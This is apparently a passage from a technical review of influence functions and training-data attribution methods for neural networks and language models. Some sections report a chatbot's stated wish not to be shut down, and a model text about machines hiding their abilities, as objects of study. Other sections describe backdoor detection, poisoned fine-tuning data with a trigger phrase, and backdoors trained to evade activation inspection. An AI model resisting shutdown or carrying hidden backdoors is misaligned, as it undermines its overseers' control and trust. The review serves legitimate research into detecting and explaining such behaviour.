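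The Bayesian scores were about as accurate as EK-FAC's on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. Kreer and colleagues retrained the network on 100 random subsets and repeated the experiment five times. The Bayesian scores had a slightly higher LDS than EK-FAC's for small datasets and a slightly lower one for large datasets, and both methods did better than TRAK and gradient similarity. The LDS varied substantially between the five repeats, but it tended to rise and fall together for the Bayesian scores, EK-FAC and gradient similarity. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions don't capture the true effects of individual examples.

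The experiment had other sources of error. The scored network trained for eight epochs and the retrained ones for only one. In the paper, the LDS is the correlation between predictions and outcomes across queries, instead of across retrained models, so the figures may not be comparable with those from other studies. The constants chosen for the Bayesian scores also correspond to damping of 50, while EK-FAC used $10^{-8}$. With damping of 50, a direction with a curvature of 1 keeps only 2% of its undamped weight. Similar scores on this test therefore don't mean that the two methods measure the same thing.

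Individual examples show the same pattern. The two methods ranked the same image as most influential for three of four ImageNet queries, but for a photograph of a lemon, images of oranges were helpful by the Bayesian scores and harmful by EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because oranges may help a model recognize fruit in general while making it harder to tell lemons from oranges.

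The method did worse on language. For Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, its LDS was 0.11, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for gradient similarity. The 0.11 was the best result from a wide search over settings, so a user without retrained models to tune against would probably get a lower score. Kreer and colleagues blame the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close the gap.

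### Detecting backdoors

The clearest success so far is on a task that doesn't require predicting the results of retraining. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the method to find inputs that activate a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model. For example, a small checkerboard pattern might make an image classifier label any picture as an aeroplane. The defender has the model and a small set of trusted inputs, but not the training data.

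One method samples parameters around the trained model and records the loss on each trusted input and on the suspect one. The suspect input has no label, so the method uses the model's own prediction instead. If the model processes the suspect input normally, the loss on it should rise and fall with the loss on at least some trusted inputs. A low correlation with all of them suggests that the model relies on something else for the suspect input.

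Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a benchmark's rating of defences, compared with 0.83 for the next best. For language models, the AUROC (the probability that a random backdoored input looks more suspicious than a random clean one) was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor, even in models that attackers had trained to hide the backdoor from methods that inspect internal activations.

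Keenan and colleagues explain the result through curvature. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact has to depend mostly on parameter directions in which the loss on trusted inputs is flat, while normal predictions depend more on steep ones. Small random changes to the parameters therefore affect backdoored and normal inputs separately. The experiments are good evidence that correlated losses can show whether two inputs rely on the same parts of a model. Detecting a backdoor is easier than tracing a behaviour to individual training examples, because the detector can combine many trusted inputs into one score.

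## The counterfactual question each method answers

Influence methods often rank the same training examples differently, and researchers usually blame approximation error. Li and colleagues argue that many methods would still disagree if they made no errors at all, because they estimate different quantities. In their framework, an influence claim has a definite meaning only after someone has made three choices:

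- The behaviour is the number to measure on the query, such as its loss.
- The intervention is the change to the training data, such as deleting an example or giving it more weight.
- The training process produces the changed model, for example by retraining from scratch or taking one gradient step.

If $B$ is the behaviour and $\theta'$ are the parameters of the changed model, the influence of a training example on the query $q$ is

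$$\mathbb E\left[B(q,\theta')-B(q,\hat\theta)\right],$$

where the expectation averages over any randomness in training.

In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, suppose the behaviour is the fit itself. Deleting the 10 lowers the fit by 2, adding a second 10 raises it by 1.2, and one gradient step on the 10 with a learning rate of 0.1 raises it by 0.6. These figures are all exact, and they differ because they measure the effects of different changes. Li and colleagues call this kind of difference specification mismatch. Approximation error is instead the difference between a score and the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

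The target determines whether an estimate is wrong. The influence formula predicts that deleting the 10 lowers the fit by 1.5. This is off by 0.5 if the target is the effect of deletion, but exact if the target is the slope of the response function multiplied by −1/4. If two methods share all three choices but disagree, at least one is wrong, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

### The methods compared

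The table adds rows for damped Gauss-Newton influence and distributional attribution to a classification by Li and colleagues. Most of the methods work with any differentiable behaviour, so the second column gives the usual behaviour for each method.

| Method | Behaviour | Intervention | Process that produces the changed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Any output | Delete the example | Retraining, from a cold or warm start |
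| Classical influence | Query loss | Tiny change in weight | Moving to the nearby minimum of the reweighted loss |
| Damped Gauss-Newton influence | Query loss or log-probability | Tiny change in weight | Optimizing while staying near the current predictions and parameters (the PBRF) |
| Gradient similarity | Query loss | Extra weight | One gradient step from the trained model |
| Trajectory methods | Query loss | Change in weight during training | Adding up single steps (TracIn) or following changes through later updates (unrolling) |
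| Distributional attribution | Distribution of an output | Delete the example or change its weight | Retraining with random seeds |

The choice of process depends partly on what the user has access to. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, consider someone who has downloaded a finished model and can't rerun its training. This user can't measure what an example contributed during training, but can still ask how sensitive the finished model is to it. As a reference, Wei and colleagues propose training the model further with and without the example, and averaging the difference in output over random batch orders. Subtracting the output of the run with all the data removes the effect of the extra training.

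They show that gradient similarity and damped influence both approximate this reference, even if the model has not converged. Their derivation adds a term to the influence formula. Let $\Delta$ be the parameter change that further training on all the data would cause. Deleting $z$ then changes the result by approximately

$$\frac1n(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\left(\nabla L(z,\tilde\theta)+\nabla^2L(z,\tilde\theta)\,\Delta\right).$$

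The second term adjusts the example's gradient for how far the model still has to move to converge. In the earlier run that stopped at 5 instead of 4, $\Delta$ is −1. The gradient for the 10 is −5, so the usual formula predicts a change of −1.25 from deleting it. Adding the second term gives −1.5, the same prediction as at the converged fit and closer to the true difference of −2.

In tests on tabular, image and text data, gradient similarity sometimes matched the effects of further training well at first but got worse as training went on. Influence functions were more stable, but never as accurate as gradient similarity at its best. The early advantage makes sense because a short training run resembles the single step that gradient similarity describes.

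When a model generates its own training data, as in reinforcement learning, removing an early reward may change what the model tries next, and so what it later learns from. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes replaying the original later data from letting the changed model collect new data. With a fixed dataset the two give the same answer, but Rege gives an example in which they have opposite signs. He also proves that replay results, even for every possible continuation, can't in general determine the effect of removing the reward when the model collects new data. They can in some special cases, such as when the model affects future data only through known action probabilities and the original run could have taken every relevant action.

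### Exact rankings on two datasets

To test how much each choice matters, Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. They ranked 1,000 training examples for each of 1,000 queries. The model has a single optimum, so they could compute the effects of finite changes very accurately. They also ran a smaller check on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network.

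The table gives Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In each row, only one of the three choices differs between the two rankings.

| Choice | Rankings compared | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Query loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
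| Behaviour | Query loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Deletion and extra weight of $10^{-5}$ | 0.980 | – |
| Intervention | Deletion and extra weight of $10^{-3}$ | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Intervention | Deletion and extra weight of $10^{-1}$ | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Process | One gradient step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.058 |

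The logit is the model's raw score for the query's class. The hard margin is that logit minus the highest logit of any other class, and the soft margin is that logit minus a smooth combination of all the others. If extra weight on a training example raises the correct class's logit by 1 and its closest rival's by 2, the example counts as helpful under the logit but harmful under the hard margin. For any one query, the soft margin ranks training examples in the same order as the loss, because the loss falls whenever the soft margin rises.

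A $\tau$ of 0.043 means that the rankings from gradient steps and the inverse Hessian put only 52% of pairs in the same order. The rankings matched much better for the most influential examples, where 38% of the top 5% in one ranking were also in the top 5% of the other, compared with about 5% for unrelated rankings. The inverse Hessian included damping of 0.01, so this result applies to the damped score rather than to exact reoptimization.

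The choice of intervention mattered less on FashionMNIST than it might appear from the table. If the training objective is an average, deleting one of the 20,000 images changes its weight by $-5\times10^{-5}$, so adding a weight of $10^{-1}$ is like adding 2,000 copies of the image. For changes closer to the size of a deletion, the rankings were almost the same.

The near-zero intervention results on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret. After Li and colleagues aligned the signs, deletion and extra weight agreed on the sign of an example's influence in only 5% and 11% of cases, far below the 50% expected by chance, plausibly because the network had not converged. Extra training would then change the query's loss in the same direction in both runs, and reversing one sign to align them would make them disagree. Uneven progress between runs could also hide the small effects of individual examples.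 These two figures are therefore weak evidence that the interventions themselves produce different rankings.

Li and colleagues also measured approximation error by keeping all three choices fixed. Linear predictions of the query's loss ranked examples less accurately as the gradient step grew, and inverse-Hessian predictions became less accurate as the extra weight increased. Predictions of the logit after one step stayed accurate because, in logistic regression, the logit is a linear function of the parameters.

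### Loss, logit or margin

Changing the measured behaviour takes little extra computation, because only the query's gradient changes and the user can reuse the same curvature approximation, but it can change the scores substantially. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit is −0.01, while the derivative of the logit itself is 1. When a user sums scores over many queries, using the loss therefore gives little weight to queries the model already answers confidently and correctly.

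Averaging a language model's loss over a whole response can also obscure the behaviour of interest. In a 50-token response, a single answer token has only a fiftieth of the weight. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, after giving 500 of them a wrong answer and another 500 an unrelated explanation. They measured detection with the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and, here, about 0.1 for a random one.

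Scores based on the answer's logit or margin found the wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the attribution method. Scores based on the explanation's loss reached only 0.11 to 0.13. Scores based on the explanation's loss were better at finding unrelated explanations. With gradient similarity, their AUPRC was 0.596, compared with 0.242 for the answer margin.

In a second experiment, 500 poisoned examples created a backdoor that made the model give a wrong answer when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. Another 500 examples contained the phrase in a harmless context. TracIn found the poisoned examples with an AUPRC of 0.872 using the answer logit, compared with 0.481 using the response's loss. Deleting the 500 examples that the logit version ranked highest, then retraining, cut the attack's success rate from 81% to 5%, as did deleting all the poisoned examples.

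This is good evidence that TracIn found examples responsible for the behaviour, because the test included retraining. But gradient similarity and TRAK had an AUPRC of at most 0.22 for every behaviour tested, so choosing a better behaviour isn't enough. The query also has to show the behaviour, because without the trigger phrase, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.31.

### Influence on an internal concept

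Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, don't correspond to any particular string of text. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead measures a concept inside the model, using a vector $v$, a direction in one layer's activations that researchers have associated with the concept. If $a(q)$ is the layer's activation on the query, the behaviour is measured as $v^\top a(q)$. The gradient of this quantity replaces the gradient of the query's loss in the influence formula.

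They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data makes it behave badly more widely:

1. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets containing extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless.
2. They chose up to five of the fine-tuned model's responses that most strongly showed a trait, either evil or sycophancy, and used them as queries.
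3. They scored every training example, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained.
4. Another language model rated how strongly the retrained model showed the trait, on a scale from 0 to 100.

For Qwen and the evil trait, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on the whole dataset. On the insecure code dataset, the model's evil rating was about 1 after training on all the data and roughly ten times higher after training on the selected examples. For sycophancy, a simpler method called Projection Difference did best on two of the datasets.

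Kowal and colleagues derive two such simpler methods by replacing parts of the formula with the identity matrix and approximating the remaining gradient with activations. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples, excluding the time to approximate the inverse Hessian.

| Method | What it compares with the query or concept | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | The example's loss gradient, using curvature and the query's loss gradient | 1,161 seconds |
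| Concept Influence | The example's loss gradient, using curvature and the concept's gradient | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | The difference in activations between the training response and the model's own response | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | The activations on the training response | 57 seconds |

The top two rows differ only in the behaviour, yet their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. Changing the behaviour can therefore matter a lot in a language model too. The retraining results suggest that the concept was a better proxy for the trait than the loss on particular responses. However, Concept Influence misses any effect an example has on layers after the one where the activation occurs, because the activation doesn't depend on them.

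Dixon and colleagues measure a concept in the model's output instead. They compare the log-probabilities of two completions, such as "striding giraffe" and "soaring cloud", dividing each log-probability by the completion's length so that longer completions don't count for more. The resulting influence ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.317 with a ranking based on activations from the same pairs of completions. The rankings differ, but the correlation doesn't show which would better predict the effect of retraining.

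The Vector Filter did best in a more realistic test. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset, which raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% of examples that the Vector Filter ranked safest also gave a benchmark score of 67, but an evil rating of 0.8. The filter uses neither gradients nor curvature, so a method can be useful for selecting data without estimating how each example changes the model.

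### Does finding wrong labels validate a method?

Many papers test attribution methods by checking whether they find mislabelled training examples. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* uses this task to check accuracy where leave-one-out retraining would take too much computation. Wei and colleagues call this a proxy task, but they also cite success at it to support their further-training reference.

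The usual version ranks examples by self-influence, so a method never has to compare two different examples. With gradient similarity, self-influence is the squared length of the example's gradient. A method could therefore detect unusual labels well and still misidentify which training examples affect a given query.

A method that perfectly predicts the results of retraining can also fail to detect mislabeled images, because leaving out one of several duplicates can have little effect even if their labels are wrong.

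Finding wrong labels also does not distinguish well between methods. In *Integrated Influence* (2025), all the methods tested performed similarly at this task on sets of 1,000 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues trained 50 models on small sets of images with a tenth of the labels wrong, and found that the share of wrong labels detected varied widely between models.

Li and colleagues used a more demanding version. They trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of them mislabelled, and ranked the images by how much they seemed to harm predictions on 5,000 trusted images. They then removed the 10% ranked most harmful and retrained. The last column gives the change in test accuracy in percentage points.

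| Method | Behaviour | AUPRC | Wrong labels in top 10% | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Loss | 0.401 | 51% | +0.6 |
| Gradient similarity | Logit | 0.345 | 39% | −0.4 |
| Gradient similarity | Hard margin | 0.402 | 51% | +0.2 |
| TracIn | Loss | 0.349 | 54% | +1.1 |
| TracIn | Logit | 0.602 | 83% | +3.2 |
| TracIn | Hard margin | 0.468 | 70% | +2.2 |
| LiSSA | Loss | 0.535 | 65% | +1.4 |
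| LiSSA | Logit | 0.421 | 49% | +0.1 |
| LiSSA | Hard margin | 0.587 | 78% | +2.2 |
| Random | – | 0.198 | 20% | −1.7 |

LiSSA does better than TracIn when the behaviour measured is the loss, but worse when it is the logit, so a comparison that used only the loss would have been misleading.

The change in accuracy closely follows the share of wrong labels removed, whichever method chose the images. Many of the smaller differences may be noise, because each setting has only three training runs and most rows have standard deviations of roughly 0.7 to 2 points. Retraining confirms that removing wrong labels helps, but adds little evidence that the scores are accurate. Testing the scores would require comparing the predicted effect of each removal with the actual effect, as the linear datamodeling score does for random subsets.

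### Choosing a question

The framework shows that two methods can disagree without either being wrong, but it doesn't determine which question a user should ask. It can also make a poor method harder to criticize, because almost any score is exact for some artificial target. Someone can therefore defend a failed prediction as the answer to a different question. That defence is convincing only if they had a reason to ask that question before seeing the result.

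Li and colleagues recommend trying several behaviours for each method and task and, where possible, checking the selected examples by retraining. In the noisy-label experiment, TracIn worked best with the logit and LiSSA with the hard margin, even though the goal was the same, so the goal alone didn't determine which behaviour to use. They could identify the best one only because they knew which labels were wrong. A user searching for unknown errors would need to plant some known ones or retrain the model.

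## What influence scores identify in language models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues drew three main conclusions from influence scores for language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. First, a small share of training sequences have far higher scores than the rest. Second, the highest-scoring sequences for larger models have a more abstract connection to the query. Third, influence nearly disappears when the key phrases of a training sequence are in reverse order. Grosse and colleagues based the first and third conclusions on measurements of the scores, and the second mostly on reading the top-ranked text. They did not test any of the conclusions by retraining.

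### Heavy-tailed scores

They scored 5 million training sequences and fitted several distributions to the top 500 scores for each query. A power law fitted best for most queries. For a query in which a chatbot asks not to be shut down, the exponent was 2.28, so sequences with at least twice a given score are about 2.4 times rarer. At the same point in the tail of a normal distribution centred on zero, they would be about two billion times rarer. (The formula that Grosse and colleagues print would make them 4.9 times rarer, but it contradicts their statement that the standard deviation is infinite.)

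For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of training sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. If influence scores were normally distributed, that share would be about 7%, so influence is highly concentrated for some queries and only modestly for others.

The scores were still small in absolute terms. A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence to the training data would raise the log-probability of the response by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries plotted. Grosse and colleagues infer that a typical response is influenced by many training sequences instead of a handful.

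This inference has a weakness, because text that the model has already learned can also get a low score. To check that the scores could detect memorization, Grosse and colleagues used six famous passages as queries, and the top sequences always contained the passage. For the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the top sequence was a book review that quotes the line in full, but its score was only 0.009. Adding another copy of the review would raise the probability of the completion by less than 1%, although the model presumably learned the line from texts like this one. Low scores therefore don't distinguish a response that combines many sources from one that the model memorized from many copies.

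### More abstract matches in larger models

Grosse and colleagues compared the top sequences for the same queries at different model sizes. The table gives some of their examples.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot refuses to be shut down | A history of Anglican bishops that contains the word "existing" | A scene from a novel in which a crew prepares to leave a lonely computer behind |
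| A word problem about selling clips | A legal text about clips on a lift | A calculation of how many friends people have on average |
| A binary search with meaningless variable names | The letters A, B and C repeated | A binary search in another programming language |
| A plan for making paperclips | The word "paper" repeated | An article about machines that might hide their abilities |
| How economists measure inflation | A text that names the Consumer Price Index | Another text that names it |

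The contrast is large, but it is hard to judge because of how the examples were selected. For three of these queries, the example from the larger model ranked second, third or fourth. Grosse and colleagues also generally left out sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, though they could not tell whether such sequences were errors or real influences. Crowdworkers who read the top sequences for seven queries found most of them relevant, but they didn't read lower-ranked sequences for comparison.

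Part of the claim about abstraction rests on measurement. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for each of two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and recomputed the scores. In the smallest model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with model size. Shared words can't explain this result, although two queries are a small sample.

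They also divided the scores among the network's layers. Averaged over 50 queries, the influence was spread evenly, but it was concentrated in the upper layers for simple facts and famous quotations, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. When they used only the middle third of the layers, the top sequence for the inflation query discussed consumer confidence and the trade deficit without naming the Consumer Price Index. A method that scores only the last layer, as much earlier work did, could miss such text.

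Grosse and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's stated wish to survive came from imitating stories and descriptions of machines, and that explaining it does not require assuming that the model was planning. They call their evidence against planning weak, because the model might have learned to plan from so many examples that no single training sequence ranked near the top for influence. The scores also came from smaller pretrained models, while the chatbot was larger and fine-tuned, so the scores concern how pretraining made such a response possible and not the effect of fine-tuning.

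### Reversed word order

Grosse and colleagues first noticed the effect of word order by reading the most influential training sequences. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", these sequences consistently mentioned the office before the name. They then wrote their own training sequences about invented facts, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and computed how strongly each would influence the model's prediction of the name.

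The sentence kept its influence when reworded, as long as the name came last, but lost much of it when the name came first. Deleting the phrase about the presidency from the reversed sentence made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. The abstract describes the influence of reversed text as near zero, which is accurate for the relation between the two phrases, but the whole sentence still had some influence.

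Translation followed the same pattern. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, most of the top 100 sequences had the English before the Mandarin. Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the order cut the scores by at least a factor of ten. But in the one example they print in full, the score fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, and a Mandarin-only sequence scored 0.020.

The results suggest that a transformer represents words it has already processed in its lower layers and forms detailed predictions of the next words in its upper layers. If so, processing "George Washington" at the start of a sentence would update different parameters from predicting the name at the end. The comparisons were controlled, so the conclusion about the scores is fairly secure. It may not hold for training, because a long training run could connect the two word orders through changes that a local approximation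 misses.

### Finding text that states a fact

Researchers can check influence scores more objectively on factual queries, because they can decide in advance which training texts support the answer. They usually compare the scores with BM25, a keyword search that, like TF-IDF, gives rare words more weight and uses no information from the model.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), by Chang and colleagues, applied TrackStar to models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on two passes through C4, a web corpus of 365 million texts and 160 billion tokens. For each query, they scored every candidate text without a keyword filter, so the search could find texts that shared no words with the query. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, TrackStar still did worse than BM25 at finding texts that support the fact.

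An earlier experiment by Akyurek and colleagues, from 2022, gave a similar result. They fine-tuned a language model on facts it did not already know, which makes the source of each fact much clearer than in pretraining. BM25 still did better than TracIn at finding the source.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues report that documents supporting a fact were among the top 500 by influence score in only 30% to 55% of cases. Ruis and colleagues argue that reasoning draws on knowledge of how to do something. For example, a worked solution to one equation could help a model solve another, although a search for the second equation's answer would not find that solution.

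Sindlinger and colleagues object that the studies by Chang and Ruis don't isolate the property they are meant to trace. A text might rank highly because of some other feature it shares with the query. The model also may not have learned a fact from the texts that state it.

### Training with and without a property

Their own removal test addresses this by establishing first which data the model needs:

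1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and remove every sentence that has it from the training data.
2. Train one model on the full data and another on what remains. Both start from the same initialization but see their data in independent orders.
3. Keep the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Score at least 5 million training sentences for each of these queries, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

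For grammar, each query is a pair of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. A model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Sindlinger and colleagues chose four constructions that they expected to depend on specific training sentences:

- *There* with a quantifier: "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars".
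- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself".
- Wh-islands: "Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?"
- Negative polarity items, words such as *anymore* that usually need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore".

The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters for datasets of up to 1.3 billion tokens, and one with 356 million parameters for the largest dataset. The table gives the models' accuracy at the smallest and largest data sizes.

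| Construction | 68 million tokens, all data | 68 million tokens, filtered | 5.6 billion tokens, all data | 5.6 billion tokens, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *There* with a quantifier | 91.7% | 68.5% | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Reflexives | 58.1% | 61.7% | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Wh-islands | 21.8% | 12.6% | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 34.0% | 18.0% | 86.0% | 54.0% |

At the largest size, filtering reduced performance on three of the four constructions to about chance or below. Performance on the *there* construction mostly persisted, probably because the construction is easy to learn and because the filter caught only 78% of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample.

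Some differences between the two models are unrelated to the removed sentences, since a new data order alone can change an answer. For reflexives at the largest size, 354 pairs went from right to wrong after filtering, but 103 went from wrong to right, so a fair number of the 354 might have changed without the filtering. The evidence is much clearer for the *there* construction, where 69 pairs changed in the expected direction and one in the other, and for negative polarity items, where the figures were 33 and one.

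### How often the methods found the construction

Much of a training sentence's influence on "The boy hurt himself" comes from content unrelated to reflexives, which might simply be about boys or injuries. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore subtract each training sentence's influence on the ungrammatical "The boy hurt herself" from its influence on the grammatical sentence. This largely cancels the effect of the shared content, so the remainder should reflect the choice between "himself" and "herself".

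The table gives the share of the top ten sentences that contained the target construction, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. GradSim stands for gradient similarity.

| Construction | Queries | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *There* with a quantifier | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | Below K-FAC |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | Below K-FAC |
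| Wh-islands | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | Level with K-FAC |
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |

Estimating curvature does not always improve results. On wh-islands, GradSim, which does not estimate curvature, found more than twice as many target sentences as TrackStar, which does, although Sindlinger and colleagues describe GradSim as consistently the weakest method.

BM25's perfect result on reflexives comes from the design of the test. The filter identified reflexive sentences by words such as "himself", and the two query sentences differ only in that word, so keyword search looks for exactly what the filter removed. The influence scores also left out the embeddings and the output layer, the parameters most closely connected to individual words, and this may have disadvantaged them further.

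The percentages depend on some debatable choices. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the filter's wh-island labels were correct, so the 50.4% for K-FAC is hard to interpret. When the test of whether a model had learned a pair corrected probabilities for sentence length, K-FAC's result rose to 46.2% on reflexives and fell to 27.5% on negative polarity items, although only eight negative polarity queries then remained. The order of the methods stayed the same.

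When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their influence on the grammatical sentence alone, as most users would, K-FAC found substantially fewer target sentences for reflexives and negative polarity items than it did when they subtracted the second score. For the other two constructions, the ordinary ranking worked nearly as well.

### Words or grammar?

Most of the sentences K-FAC retrieved with the right construction also contained the query's key word. At the largest size, this was true of 96% of those with reflexives, 89% of those with *there* and a quantifier, and 79% of those with negative polarity items. A query with "himself" therefore mostly retrieved other sentences with "himself", and rarely ones with "herself". Grosse and colleagues observed that smaller models' top sequences mostly share words with the query. These results fit that pattern, since even the larger GPT-2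 model has less than half as many parameters as their smallest model.

Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the retrieved sentences without the target construction were still grammatically relevant in indirect ways, as in the earlier example "the boy hurt his knee". For negative polarity items, some contained only a negation or only a polarity item. But the researchers identified these kinds of relevance after inspecting the results, and negation is common in ordinary English, so some random sentences would also count as relevant.

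For three constructions, the share of target sentences changed only modestly with the amount of training data, but for reflexives it was significantly higher in the models trained on less data. At the smallest size, however, filtering had slightly improved accuracy on reflexives, so there was little sign that the model had learned the construction from those sentences. A high share can therefore reflect matching words even when the evidence for a causal connection is weak.

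The top ten also provide only a coarse test of the scores, because two rankings can do about equally well on it even if they order most of the training data differently. Sindlinger and colleagues compared versions of the curvature calculation that used either the query batching of Grosse and colleagues or compressed gradients, on 16 queries per construction. The Spearman correlations between the resulting rankings were only 0.20 to 0.75, yet query batching trailed the best version by at most six percentage points on the share of target sentences in the top ten.

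### Facts that survive filtering

For the factual experiments, Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark of 7,731 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. A model had to choose the right answer from a list under three different wordings. The model from the grammar experiments did this for only 3.6% of the facts, so the researchers also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and it succeeded on 13.4%. They then considered only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences.

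For each fact a model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the entities, unless that entity appeared in at least 30,000 sentences, because removing all mentions of a country such as France would have changed the training data too much.

| Training data | Facts considered | Correct, all data | Correct, filtered | Learned, then lost | Learned and kept | Gained after filtering |
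|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General corpus, 5.6 billion tokens | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 61 | 30 |
| Wikipedia, 4.8 billion tokens | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 398 | 158 |

Of the 659 facts that the full Wikipedia model got right, the filtered model still got 398 (60%) right. The filter may have missed some ways of naming an entity, but the model could also have reached some correct answers from how common an answer is or from related facts. Filtering even helped with some facts. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw could stop a model from wrongly choosing it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

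The influence methods also did worse on facts than on grammar. TrackStar did best, but most of its top ten sentences still lacked at least one of the two entities. K-FAC did nearly as well, and BM25 did worse. But BM25 did substantially better when the score for a wrong answer was not subtracted, because the subtraction leaves it matching little more than the name of the right one.

The test was easier than a search of the whole corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues drew 5 million ordinary sentences, then added all the removed sentences for each fact. Wikipedia has about 39 times as many ordinary sentences, so in a full search the removed sentences would have to outrank far more others. Many of the facts tested also may not have depended on the removed sentences. If the changes in both directions were mostly random, about 158 of the 261 lost facts would have been lost even without the removal.

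However, the scoring was strict. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and all of these counted as misses. Yet the filter had treated some such sentences as support for the fact and removed them.

### Causes that do not state the answer

A training sentence that mentions Paris without saying it is the capital of France can still help a model give that answer. For example, a model might choose between Paris and Lyon by adding up points. Sentences stating the fact give Paris a total of 1 point, all other mentions of Paris give it 3, and Lyon has 2. Paris still wins 3 to 2 if the sentences stating the fact are removed, but Lyon wins 2 to 1 if the other mentions are removed. The other mentions are therefore necessary for the right answer, and an accurate causal method should rank them highly even though none of them states it.

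A sentence that states the fact can also have little influence if thousands of others state it too, as with the line from *Anna Karenina*. A keyword search such as BM25 would still find it, so BM25 and an influence method can return different lists even when both work as intended.

Retraining experiments that Sindlinger and colleagues cite also indicate that models can learn from text that doesn't directly state what they learn. Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) found that removing sentences in which two entities occur together only partly keeps a model from learning a fact about them. In grammar, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training data, and the models still learned the construction from related ones. However, when Oba and colleagues (2024) inserted invented words into training sentences, the models learned from direct examples but didn't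 generalize from indirect ones.

An influence score may still measure causal effect even if it fails to retrieve the text that states a fact. Retrieving that text doesn't confirm the score either, because the text may share words with the query without having affected the answer. Not every surprising result is a hidden cause. For example, Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the short fragments among their results to the rescaling of gradients.

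A more direct test is to remove the top-ranked text and retrain. Li and colleagues did this in their backdoor experiment on a fine-tuned model, and the attack then mostly failed. In the GPT-2 filtering experiments, Sindlinger and colleagues instead chose which sentences to remove by their content. This can show that a kind of sentence matters, but not that the highest-scoring sentences matter more than others of the same kind.

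The single-name sentences would be a good first test. One model could be trained without the thousands of mentions of Paris that score highest, and another without the same number chosen at random. Repeating both runs with several seeds would show whether the scores predict which answers change. All the experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues took 1,730 GPU-hours, so this should be feasible for models of the size they used. The 52-billion-parameter model would need far more compute. Because single sequences have such small effects in that model, the test would also have to remove large groups, for which adding up individual scores is less reliable.
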